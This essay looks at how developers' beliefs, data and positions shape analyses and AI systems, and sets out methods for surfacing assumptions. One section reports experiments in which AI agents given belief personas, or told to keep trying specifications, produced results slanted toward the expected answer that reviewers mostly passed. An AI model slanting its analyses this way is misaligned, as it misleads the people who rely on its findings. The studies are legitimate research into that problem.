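The finding about 71 teams is fragile because it depends on how four of them were coded, whether that coding was an error or a choice. Each side also ran a large set of alternative models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, using a lenient test of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found an effect in three, all of them the original model or close variants of it. Each side chose which models were reasonable enough to include, and each side's results supported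 its own position.

The wide variation between teams is undisputed. Competent people with the same question and the same data reached opposite answers through ordinary choices about what to measure and whom to include. It is still unclear whether their politics influenced those choices.

### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Researchers can assign a belief to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs its own analysis, which they cannot do with people. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did this with the same immigration question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating a belief for immigration (20 agents) or against it (20 agents), and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. None of the personas included a request for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, with access to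 the earlier results, and then chose one model to report.

The pro-immigration agents reported more positive effects than the anti-immigration agents, by an average of 0.020. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028 and conclude that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the human "ideological gap". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because they classed a human team as anti-immigration if it strongly believed that immigration reduces support for social programmes, and as pro-immigration if it doubted this. A person can expect that effect and still favour immigration. One commenter on the Substack post had libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for these programmes. The 0.028 gap is therefore between teams that expected different answers, not necessarily teams with different politics.

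The agents' logs are more informative than the 72 per cent figure because they show how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap then widened with each round, and again when each agent chose which model to report. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent both found a small negative effect in a simple model. The first recorded it as a consistent pattern, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The pro-immigration agents also had about twice the odds of measuring immigration by yearly flows, which tended to give positive results. This is one of the five choices Borjas and Breznau had picked out in the human teams.

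The two sides still differed by 0.008 after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with public opinion. Beliefs also shifted the results on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

Checking the finished analyses did not expose the problem. Across the four questions, an AI reviewer passed 86 per cent of the reports, at similar rates for opposing personas. In 31 of 40 sampled analyses, most of the human experts who rated the analysis found no major error. Someone who reviews only the final design could easily miss that the search for it was slanted.

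Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that belief alone had less influence than instructions to find support for a hypothesis. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three questions, one of which was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Others told the agent to look for evidence in its favour, and the strongest encouraged it to keep trying specifications until one supported the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed modestly between the "plausible" and "implausible" prompts, but was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the question. An AI auditor rejected 57 per cent of the analyses under the strongest prompt and 21 per cent under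 the sceptical one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The amount of searching may explain why the two studies disagree. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models and look at the results as it went, and the gap they found was almost absent at the start. Bertran and colleagues set no such quota, so their agents may have had fewer chances to pick a result they preferred. Bertran and colleagues also always fixed the exact quantity to estimate in advance, but this does not seem to explain the disagreement, because a similar gap remained when Miao and colleagues tried it.

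Because only the prompt changed, these experiments can establish cause, which the human study cannot. They show that a stated belief is enough to tilt a series of defensible choices. But they can't measure how strongly a developer's beliefs do so, because a persona is an instruction, which language models are built to follow, whereas a developer has colleagues, habits and a reputation. Bertran and colleagues leave open how much the agents' analyses overlap with those people would do. The results do apply directly to a developer who hands the analysis to an agent, because the developer's description of the problem then works much like a persona. Language models also have political leanings of their own. An agent makes it cheap to keep searching until it finds a welcome answer, at about $1.68 for 100 models.

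### Biased programmers or biased data

The closest test on people who build AI systems is a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each engineer to write a program that predicts a person's score on a mathematics test from the kind of facts found in a job application. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew. They also fed in pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex, to see whether the predictions changed.

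Engineers were randomly assigned to groups. One group got representative training data. The others got data with realistic flaws in who was included. Of these, one group also got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another got the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

Biased predictions came mainly from biased training data, and the engineers' own characteristics mattered much less. Engineers with better data produced less biased programs. About a third of that benefit came through effort, because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to financial incentives. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code.

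That result is a serious problem for the idea that a company can remove bias by hiring different programmers. It is weakest for the groups least represented in the industry, because only about 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The typical bootcamp participant also had less than a year of work experience.

Still, the engineers' backgrounds did matter in another way. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated, so they tended to go wrong about the same people. This affects what a manager gains by combining their work. Suppose each programmer's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between two programmers' errors is ρ. The error of their averaged prediction then has variance

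(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

If two programmers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 (both correlations are invented for illustration). A mixed-gender pair can therefore do better than two men even if neither member is less biased than anyone else. Averaging does not correct a mistake that both programmers share, such as one learned from the same flawed data.

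The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

The experiment also left out the choices that matter most in scoping. Cowgill and colleagues decided what to predict, which people to test, what counted as a good prediction and which training data to use. Outside an experiment, someone at the company chooses the data, so "biased data" and "biased programmers" are competing explanations only for an engineer who receives the data from someone else.

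### The people who make the data

Much of the data for image-recognition systems comes from workers hired to collect and label pictures. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who did this work. Clients expected them to be quick and objective. But the tasks involved ideas about identity, such as demographic categories or types of clothing, and workers relied on their own perspectives to decide what belonged in each category. When a client's instructions did not address this, social biases entered the data unintentionally.

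The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* describes fieldwork at two labelling companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, on how far labels reflect the workers' own judgement and how far they reflect what others impose on them. The client writes the categories and the instructions, and a worker who needs the next job has little reason to question them. An odd label may therefore reflect either the worker's view or the client's. The fieldwork is good evidence of how positionality gets into a dataset, though interviews and observation cannot measure how much of the final data it changes.

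Even a worker's own view depends partly on how the client asks for it. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), labellers whom researchers encouraged to draw on their lived experience gave different reasons for their decisions, and their labels varied more. The reasoning shifted most among people who had not been selected for relevant experience. Screening workers by identity may therefore achieve less than asking better questions. The study was preliminary, with 104 North American participants and 30 artificial, deliberately difficult examples.

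Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) tested the link between developers and bias more directly in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, an audit of Bengali sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is. They trained two existing language models, mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, on each of the 19 public datasets they found, producing 38 models. They then gave these models sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. One model scored "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 out of 1 when the sentence used *pani*, the usual word for water in Bangladesh, and 0.11 when it used *jol*, the usual word among Indian Bengalis.

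Of the 38 models, 61 per cent rated male identities more positively than female ones, and 24 per cent did the reverse. On religion, 61 per cent favoured Muslim identities and 24 per cent Hindu ones. On nationality, 50 per cent favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26 per cent Indian ones. Developers of 12 of the datasets answered a survey about their backgrounds, and most identified as male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. Overall, the models leaned towards the groups that most of these developers belonged to.

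Das and colleagues nevertheless found no statistically significant link between a developer's background and the direction of a model's bias. The p-values were 0.77 for gender, 0.27 for religion and 1.0 for nationality, and only values below 0.05 are usually considered significant. But the test covered only a dozen datasets, mostly from similar people, so it would probably have missed even a sizeable effect.

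The stronger evidence comes from comparing models trained on data from the same developers. Two of the datasets produced a consistent bias towards women when Das and colleagues used them to train the multilingual model, but a bias towards men when they used them to train the Bengali one. Since the developers of each dataset were the same in both cases, their beliefs alone did not determine the direction of the bias.

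### Outlook, data, incentives and the employer

On present evidence, a team that wants less biased predictions should improve its data before it addresses its members' opinions. Cowgill and colleagues give the clearest support for this, and the Bengali audit suggests that the team should also check its starting model. Incentives are harder to rank because they worked best when the data were good, so a bonus for fairness may achieve little if the engineers have only a poor sample.

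It is easy to underestimate the employer's influence because, in most of these studies, a researcher took the employer's place and gave everyone the same task. At CarCorp, the car-finance company, a data scientist with different politics would have faced the same missing records and the same budget. The company's position had already narrowed the options too far for anyone's personal outlook to make much difference.

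Personal outlook can influence decisions more when the options are still open and nobody can check the answer against a known outcome. These conditions are more typical of project scoping than of a graded assignment. None of these experiments let people decide which problem to solve or whether to build anything, so they may understate the effect of outlook on those decisions, but they do not show that the effect is large.

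The correlated errors are the most useful result for staffing. Cowgill and colleagues measured them in predictions. It is plausible that they also occur in judgements about goals, but this is a guess. If they do, quick agreement among colleagues with similar backgrounds is weak evidence that they have chosen the right target. A manager would learn more by having people with different training write down their assumptions before they hear each other's.

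## Why developers often miss their own assumptions

A programmer at the imagined hospital could leave the alert threshold at 0.5 for different reasons. One doesn't notice there is a decision to make, because the software sets the number by default. Another notices, but considers it a technical matter on which engineers follow standard practice. A third sees that with a threshold of 0.5, some patients will decline without a warning, and tells a manager, who answers that the launch date is fixed.

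These situations need different remedies. A programmer who has not noticed the choice needs a prompt, such as a list of questions or a colleague from another field. One who calls it technical needs an argument, such as a calculation showing that a cutoff of 0.5 treats a missed patient as no worse than a false alarm. One who lacks the power to act needs a manager who will listen, or a rule that obliges the team to settle the matter before launch. An ethics course might help a programmer who has not noticed the choice, but it would not help one whose manager has already refused.

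A team leader can often tell the situations apart by asking why the threshold is 0.5, since "it's the default" and "I raised that in March" are different answers. Researchers who study finished work have a harder time because all three programmers deliver the same program.

### What researchers present as valuable

The most systematic evidence on what machine-learning researchers overlook comes from their own papers. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every property that each paper presented as desirable, starting with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and adding other values as they found them.

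Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation (working well beyond the original data) in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers named no social need that the work might meet, 17 named one without explaining the connection, and 15 gave at least some explanation. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it briefly, and one discussed it.

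Such coding involves judgement, so two people coded 40 per cent of the papers. They agreed 87 per cent of the time on which values a sentence expressed, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored a moderate 0.45 for the values in each paper and 0.79 for whether it discussed harms. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define these values in ways that help to concentrate power. This is an interpretation of the texts and is more open to dispute than the counts.

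The authors may have thought of harms they didn't mention. Conference papers are short, and researchers write them to persuade reviewers from the same field. An author who worried about surveillance but expected reviewers to find it irrelevant would have left it out. Birhane and colleagues therefore treat the papers as evidence of what authors believe their community values.

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a broader impact statement, a short passage on how the work might affect society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that efficiency came up in 90 of the statements it examined, or 30 per cent. Some researchers linked efficiency to harms such as a loss of privacy, and some of them evidently would not have raised these concerns without the prompt. Others presented it as a benefit without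 connecting it to any particular outcome for society, although the statements were meant to address effects on society.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They settled on ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and used word lists to find the same values in the rest. Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. Abstracts in fields such as human–computer interaction mentioned openness more often, and novelty less often, than those in traditional computing fields. The values computer scientists present therefore depend partly on the colleagues they write for.

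However, word lists identify values only roughly. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling on their own papers, it tended to find values that are easy to spot and miss subtler ones. Abstracts also have little room to discuss harms, so the larger study cannot confirm that researchers rarely discuss them.

For *Products of Positionality* (2024), Scheuerman and Brubaker interviewed technology workers who develop computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They found that the workers' positionality shaped how their products defined identity, and that gaps in the workers' experience led to unforeseen results. Scheuerman and colleagues found the same among workers hired to label images. A developer who has never had trouble with a category such as gender has little reason to ask how a product should define it.

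### Developers' priorities and the public's

If developers miss things that other people would see, their stated priorities might differ from the public's. To test this, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people who matched the US census on age, race, income and other traits, 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 175 AI practitioners. After the researchers removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Each respondent picked the five most important of 12 values, rated some of the values for particular systems, and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

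The practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did. They picked safety and performance less often, and did not put performance first. Among the public, 76 per cent picked safety, and more than 60 per cent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers' choices were close to the public's.

When practitioners rated values for a particular system, such as a bank's loan model, they gave most of them less importance than the public did. After adjustment for background, their ratings for privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency were between 0.06 and 0.10 lower, on a scale where a typical member of the public gave about 0.8. These gaps are real but small. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that differences in race and gender account for about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Black respondents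 and women tended to rate the values higher, but only 2.2 per cent of the practitioners were Black and 40 per cent were women, compared with 15 and 52 per cent of the public sample.

Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to lean liberal (52 per cent did), which explained about 27 per cent of the difference between the two groups' views of fairness. Recruitment may have added to the difference, because people who volunteer for a survey on responsible AI may care about fairness more than their colleagues do. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company.

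The gap is a reason to suspect that developers have blind spots. Jakesch and colleagues point to the *false consensus effect*, in which members of a homogeneous group assume everyone else shares their opinion. A team that ranks safety below fairness, and assumes the public does too, could design a product around a preference its users do not have.

But developers can have different priorities from the public without overlooking anything. A developer may know that the public puts safety first and still rank it lower for a film recommender because little can go wrong. The groups may also have understood the words differently, which the survey did not explore. To show a blind spot, researchers would have to ask practitioners to predict the public's answers and find that they predicted badly. Even that would not show that the public was right. Jakesch and colleagues warn against concluding that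 developers ought to put safety first because most respondents did.

### Calling a choice technical

Few researchers argue in print that machine learning is neutral. Birhane and colleagues list the usual forms of this idea: long-term effects are too hard to predict, social effects lie outside a researcher's expertise, and critics should blame whoever deployed the system with bad data. Each contains some truth, since an engineer, for example, often cannot predict how a customer will use a model. But an engineer who says this has already noticed that the model may affect people, and is disputing who should deal with those effects.

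The same reasoning appears in *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025), an interview study of 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents for business use. In one scenario, an agent assigns jobs to field workers. It favours men, younger workers and people without children because they more often accept irregular hours, and employers use the results to decide on bonuses and dismissals. The interviewer revealed these facts step by step and asked each time whether they changed the participant's answer.

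Roberts and Zarrin expected people to reason with the 12 values from Jakesch and colleagues' survey, but most people rarely did. Some argued from the law and the customer's wishes, others from technical safeguards, and others from moral duty. A software engineer said responsibility lies with a tool's users and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A product manager took the opposite view, saying that "it doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

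The software engineer's answer can't be explained by a failure to notice the problem, because the interviewer had spelled it out. The answer also leaves part of the problem unsolved. In another scenario, participants had to decide whether an agent that buys supplies should consider carbon emissions always, by default, or only if the customer asks. A company that wants to leave the choice to its customers still has to set the default, and many customers will never change it.

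The three styles of reasoning are less reliable than the quotations, because each interview lasted 30 minutes and nobody cross-checked how the answers were sorted. The study also uses one engineering manager's remarks to illustrate reasoning from safeguards, but elsewhere describes the same manager as consistently focused on the customer.

A developer can see that a choice involves judgement and still want to treat it as technical. Widder interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023 for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). One was an engineer whose company required a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, data and limits. He found many of his own answers "subjective", because a colleague with the same model and data might answer differently. He saw this as a defect, so his team was building software to fill in the card automatically. A colleague's different answer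 could have revealed an assumption, but the team would never see the disagreement if the software produced a single answer.

### Seeing a problem without the power to act

Other developers notice a choice and object to it, but are overruled. Widder interviewed a woman working on virtual reality, the only woman of colour on her team. The system showed users white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that people with one hand could use, both of which a well-known competitor already offered. She cited research on how diversity brings users back. When that failed, she described how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. She was told that nobody had asked for these features. The team made the hands grey, which she disliked as a "colorblind" solution.

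Her case also shows how one person's lack of power can combine with other people's belief that a choice is neutral. Grey doesn't favour any real skin colour, so it can look as if nobody made a decision. But grey hands did nothing for users who wanted hands like their own or who had only one hand.

For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations who were already trying to put ethical values into practice. One engineer on conversational systems imagined that discussions about values had happened "above my pay grade". By the time the project reached the engineer, managers had cleared the ethics and chosen the values to implement. Another participant's team was automating street lights for a client and wanted to prioritise areas with high crime, so that people there would not be without light. The client objected that vandals would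 keep breaking the lights and repairs would pile up. The team stopped pressing the point, and it "went into the backlog".

The client weighed maintenance costs against safety, and a city might reasonably have wanted to hear both sides. As far as the interview shows, the people living on those streets had no say, and the developers who had raised the issue could take it only to the client.

Noticing assumptions can also burden developers. Some of Varanasi and Goyal's participants became their team's expert on ethics because nobody else would, and did the work on top of their normal jobs, often without formal credit. Two said the strain had led them to give up these duties. In Widder's interviews, a machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the ethics paperwork for one product and then had to do it for every later one. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners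 for *Beyond the Algorithm*. They said pressure for speed adds to the problem, and many also described weak enforcement of ethical standards.

### Training, division of labour and numbers

Shared training is the usual explanation for why a whole team can overlook the same assumption. People who learned the same methods from the same papers tend to see the same choices as normal, so nobody questions them. The differences between subfields that Jiang and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation. But the survey by Jakesch and colleagues gives it little support, because familiarity with machine learning did not predict different ratings for any value. Familiarity with user research did predict higher ratings for several, including privacy and fairness. Perhaps technical training affects which choices people think of as involving values more than it affects what they value, though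 no study here tests this directly.

There is clearer evidence that division of labour leads developers to miss their assumptions. The engineer who spoke of a pay grade assumed that someone senior had settled the ethics. Senior people may never see the thresholds and features that engineers choose later. At CarCorp, the car-finance company, business analysts proposed the credit-score cut-off of 500 and a data scientist tried to make it work, so neither had to defend the whole plan. When one colleague does all the ethics paperwork, the rest of the team misses a chance to think about the ethics.

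Numbers carry more authority than other kinds of evidence. Three of Varanasi and Goyal's participants gave low priority to values with no standard measure, such as avoiding harm, and attended first to those they could score. The woman on the virtual-reality team began with published research because she expected her own experience to count for less. Measurement can also help, and Widder credits the *Gender Shades* project with making facial recognition's failures widely known by documenting how it performs across gender and skin type. But a team makes a mistake when it treats a value as unimportant because nobody has yet found a way to measure it.

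### The bias blind spot

Even developers who know that people's assumptions affect their work may think their own work is unaffected. In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term *bias blind spot* for people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In three surveys, people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport.

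A further experiment ruled out simple ignorance of the bias as the explanation. Participants rated themselves on a set of personal qualities, and many placed themselves above average. The researchers then explained that people commonly overrate themselves and asked participants how accurate their ratings were. Most of those who had rated themselves above average insisted that their ratings were accurate.

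Pronin and Matthew Kugler later attributed much of the effect to introspection. People judge whether others are biased by their behavior, but judge themselves by examining their own thoughts, which doesn't reveal biases that operate unconsciously. Participants who first read about the limits of introspection rated themselves about as prone to bias as other people.

These experiments tested everyday judgements, and no participant had to choose a target variable or a threshold. If the effect carries over to design work, asking team members whether they are biased will achieve little, because they will look inward and sincerely report that they are not. Asking what they chose, and what else they could have chosen, gives their colleagues something to check. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with engineers, a plain reminder about bias had a weak effect, which is consistent with this but has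 other possible explanations.

### Developers who do see their choices

Some fieldwork contradicts the picture of developers who think their work is objective. In *Critique and Contribute* (2017), Gina Neff and colleagues drew on long-term ethnographic observation of academic data scientists, volunteer projects and engineering teams. The data scientists they observed already knew what critics often point out, that data need interpretation and make sense only in context, and they grappled with this daily. The makers of the Allegheny tool likewise called their own feature cut-offs "rather arbitrary". Developers like these don't need to be told that data are subjective.

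The two bodies of evidence may describe different people. Academic and volunteer projects often leave more time for discussion than company projects with a launch date. Or the same people may talk freely about judgement calls with colleagues but leave them out of their published papers. The counts by Birhane and colleagues could not show whether this happens.

Nobody can yet say which of the three situations is most common. Much of the evidence about developers' reasoning comes from interviews with small groups, from Malone-Gawu's nine people to Widder's 75. These interviews can show that a situation occurs and how it unfolds, but not how often it occurs. Recruitment also skews the samples towards people who lack power. Varanasi and Goyal looked for practitioners who already worked on ethical values, and some of Widder's participants came to him with concerns that their employers had ignored.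 A developer who has never noticed a choice is unlikely to volunteer for such a study, and could not describe the choice in an interview.

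## How a team can list its own assumptions

People who search their own minds for bias tend to find none, so a team does better to start from its decisions. An *assumption register* is a written list of a project's assumptions and value-laden choices. Each entry includes a reason, an alternative the team rejected, an owner, and a condition for reopening it. A team can write a first version before looking at any data and correct it later.

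### A first pass in five steps

The hospital that wants overnight alerts can serve as the example again. Its team would take these steps:

1. Write the goal in one sentence, without mentioning the technology. "Nurses reach declining patients sooner at night" is a goal. "Predict which patients will decline" is already a solution, and a team that begins there has skipped the question of whether to build anything.
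2. List what must be true for the system to help.
3. Name who gains and who loses, including people who never use the system. A patient who declines may get help an hour earlier. A patient who is well may lose a night's sleep, and others may wait longer while the nurse answers alerts.
4. For each choice, write down a rejected alternative that a sensible person might have preferred. If nobody on the team can think of one, ask someone outside it.
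5. Enter each assumption and choice in the register.

The list of what must be true deserves the most time. The easiest way to write it is to trace the program's effect through to the patient. Vital signs must change before a patient declines. Staff must take readings often enough to catch the change. The alert must reach a nurse, the nurse must be free to come, and the nurse must be able to do something useful. If each of these five assumptions independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the program would have about a four in ten chance of failing even though the team had good reason to be confident in each assumption.

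Members should write their lists separately before comparing them, since quick agreement proves little. Three of the hospital's entries might then look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Assumption or choice | Reason | Rejected alternative | Owner | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses miss declining patients because nobody sees the pattern in the readings, not because the ward is short of nurses. | In 14 of the last 20 missed cases, the record already contained abnormal readings. | Spend the money on another night nurse. | Director of nursing | In the next 20 missed cases, more than half the patients had no reading in the four hours before. |
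| A transfer to intensive care counts as a decline. | The records list every transfer with its time. | Pay doctors to label declines from the notes of 2,000 patients. | Senior ward doctor | Doctors review 100 patients who stayed on the ward and find more than five who declined. |
| The program alerts a nurse when the probability of decline exceeds 0.2, so a missed decline counts as four times as bad as a false alarm. | Ward managers thought four needless visits a fair price for catching one decline. | A threshold of 0.1, which treats a missed decline as nine times as bad. | Medical director | Nurses leave more than one alert in ten unanswered for 15 minutes. |

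The entry about nurses is the hardest to write because its alternative would end the project, and it is also the one a programmer is least likely to think of. Each entry's owner has authority over its subject. A data scientist could write all three entries, but doesn't have the authority to hire a nurse or decide how many false alarms a ward should put up with. Each condition is something a person can count, so the team can't argue later about whether it has been met.

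### Setting opposed groups against each other

A team whose members agree from the start will list few assumptions. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the management scholars Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed a method called *strategic assumption surfacing and testing* to address this problem. It begins by dividing people into groups, with the members of each group as like-minded as possible and the groups as different from one another as possible. Each group defends a different plan and asks what it must assume about every interested party for its plan to be the best.

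The groups then ask whether the plan would suffer if the opposite of each assumption were true, and drop the assumption if it would not. They rate each remaining assumption on how important it is to the plan and how certain they are that it is true. Each group then presents its important but uncertain assumptions in a debate, and the other groups attack them. Finally, the groups try to agree on a common set of assumptions, and where they cannot, they work out what information would settle the disagreement.

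In an early application, managers at a drug company disagreed about whether to raise, lower or hold the price of a drug, largely because of an assumption about how much doctors cared about price. At the hospital, one group could defend the alert program and another the extra night nurse. The first group would have to assume that nurses have time to answer alerts, while the second would have to assume that the hospital can recruit another nurse and that this nurse will spot a pattern others have missed. Neither group would have much reason to write down its own weak point if it were working alone.

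Some experimental evidence supports this kind of structured conflict. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that debated opposed plans, groups that had a devil's advocate, and groups that simply sought consensus. The debating groups brought out the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, so managers have to count lower morale as a drawback of structured conflict.

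The certainty ratings are the method's weak point. If everyone is sure of a false assumption, they will rate it as certain and never debate it. The method also needs real disagreement. Five engineers with the same training can act out a debate about whether to hire a nurse, but they will probably miss what a night nurse would have said. A junior programmer may also not criticize a plan made by the manager who decides on promotions.

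### Examining one's own position

*Reflexivity* means deliberately examining how one's position and choices shape one's work. The workbooks by Leslie and colleagues for British civil servants treat it as a group habit. In one activity, participants consider how public bodies might use AI on data about them. In another, they map the steps of a project from design to deployment. The CARE and Act framework then gives them prompts for each step: consider the context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes, positionality and power, engage inclusively, and act responsibly.

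These exercises are inexpensive and need no technical skill. A civil servant who has just imagined a computer scoring their own tax return may well ask better questions about a system that scores other people's. But any exercise that asks people to reflect on their own position relies on introspection, which is limited by the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias more readily in others than in oneself.

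Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, borrow the term *choice moments* from qualitative research for the points in a project where a decision has an outsized influence on the result. In machine learning, the people who label the data make some of these decisions. Their example is software that detects toxic comments, where people disagree about what counts as harassment, partly because of their own experience. They have the data scientist label a sample of the comments too. A program then summarises each person's labelling habits as a "fingerprint" and compares the fingerprints, even when people have labelled different comments. It can also group the labellers to reveal commonly held views.

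The data scientist thus learns whose judgements theirs resemble, which they could not learn through introspection. The hospital could do a simple version by hand. The data scientist and several night nurses would each read the notes of the same 50 patients and mark who had declined. If the nurses marked patients who were drowsy but had normal readings, and the data scientist did not, the team would have found an assumption about what "decline" means and could add it to the register. The comparison would not show who was right. It also works only for choices that people can express as labels, so it cannot settle whether the team should hire a nurse instead.

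### Questions from three ethical theories

Value-based engineering is the most formal method of the group. It applies IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 and the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2022. A team first describes the planned system and the people it affects. It then questions the plan using three ethical theories, sorts the answers by the value at stake, ranks the values, and turns them into requirements for the engineers. One of the method's principles is that a company must be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns.

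Applied to the hospital's program, the theories lead to quite different questions:

- *Utilitarianism* judges actions by their consequences for everyone. The team asks what benefits and harms would follow if many hospitals used the program. One harm might be that nurses hear so many alerts that they start to ignore them.
- *Virtue ethics* is concerned with character. The team asks what kind of people the program would make of those who live with it. Nurses might become less observant if they come to rely on a screen.
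- *Duty ethics*, or deontology, holds that some principles bind everyone whatever the consequences. The team asks which of its members' own principles the program could undermine. One might be that nobody should be left alone at night because a computer gave them a low score.

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested whether these questions bring out more values than ordinary product planning. Of the 71 master's students in information systems who took part, 12 worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, mostly in pairs, on a system for seeing doctors online. After about six hours of lectures on planning, the students drew up a *product roadmap*, a plan of features based on technical trends, competitors and what users seem to need. After six more hours on the ethical theories, they went through the same product again with the three questions.

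The roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 ideas related to values. The ethical questions then produced 17.8 more, not counting repeats from the same student's or team's roadmap. The number of possible adverse effects rose from none to ten. Participants also thought of about five groups of people whom the product would affect, beyond the two or so in the roadmap. Technical values, such as ease of use and security, made up 62 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps and 5 per cent of those produced by the ethical questions. Of the ideas the questions produced, 51 per cent concerned individuals, such as their free time or control over their lives. Environmental values hardly came up with either method, even for a bicycle delivery service.

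These differences are large, but the theories may not explain all of them. Students had to list harms for the utilitarian analysis, whereas for the roadmap they had to consider technology, competition and users, so it is not very surprising that they listed harms only when asked. They also always did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better and had had more teaching by the time they reached the ethical questions. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and tried to offset it by counting only new ideas. A third group, told only to list who might be harmed and how, would have shown what the theories add. Without that group, the experiment is good evidence that teams should ask about harms, but weaker evidence that they should use the three theories to do so.

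The same caution applies to the comparison between theories. The utilitarian question produced 9.3 value ideas, the virtue question 5.9 and the duty question 2.5, but the students always answered them in that order, and an idea counted only once. They had already listed many of the obvious ideas by the time they reached duty. The later questions produced rarer ideas, such as gratitude and tact, which is a reason to keep those questions even if they add fewer ideas.

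A team that starts from a published list of values, such as fairness and transparency, may overlook others that matter to its project. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an earlier article by the same two researchers, questions whether a list drawn up in advance can capture a technology's wide-ranging effects. Such a list would probably have led the students to privacy, but not to their worry that a talking bear might hold back a child's creativity. Lists do help people who are new to the subject if they come with examples. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, in which illustrative cases and open-ended questions made it easier to grasp what a value meant in practice.

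### Cards that set values beside harms

Few product teams have six hours to discuss moral philosophy. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a lighter method for designers who are still sketching ideas. The toolkit has 24 cards, each with a definition, an example and some questions. Fourteen describe values that a design can promote, and ten describe values that it should protect from harm. The toolkit also includes a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or detect, and a blank map with two axes. A designer puts one card on each axis and places product ideas between them to see which value each idea sacrifices.

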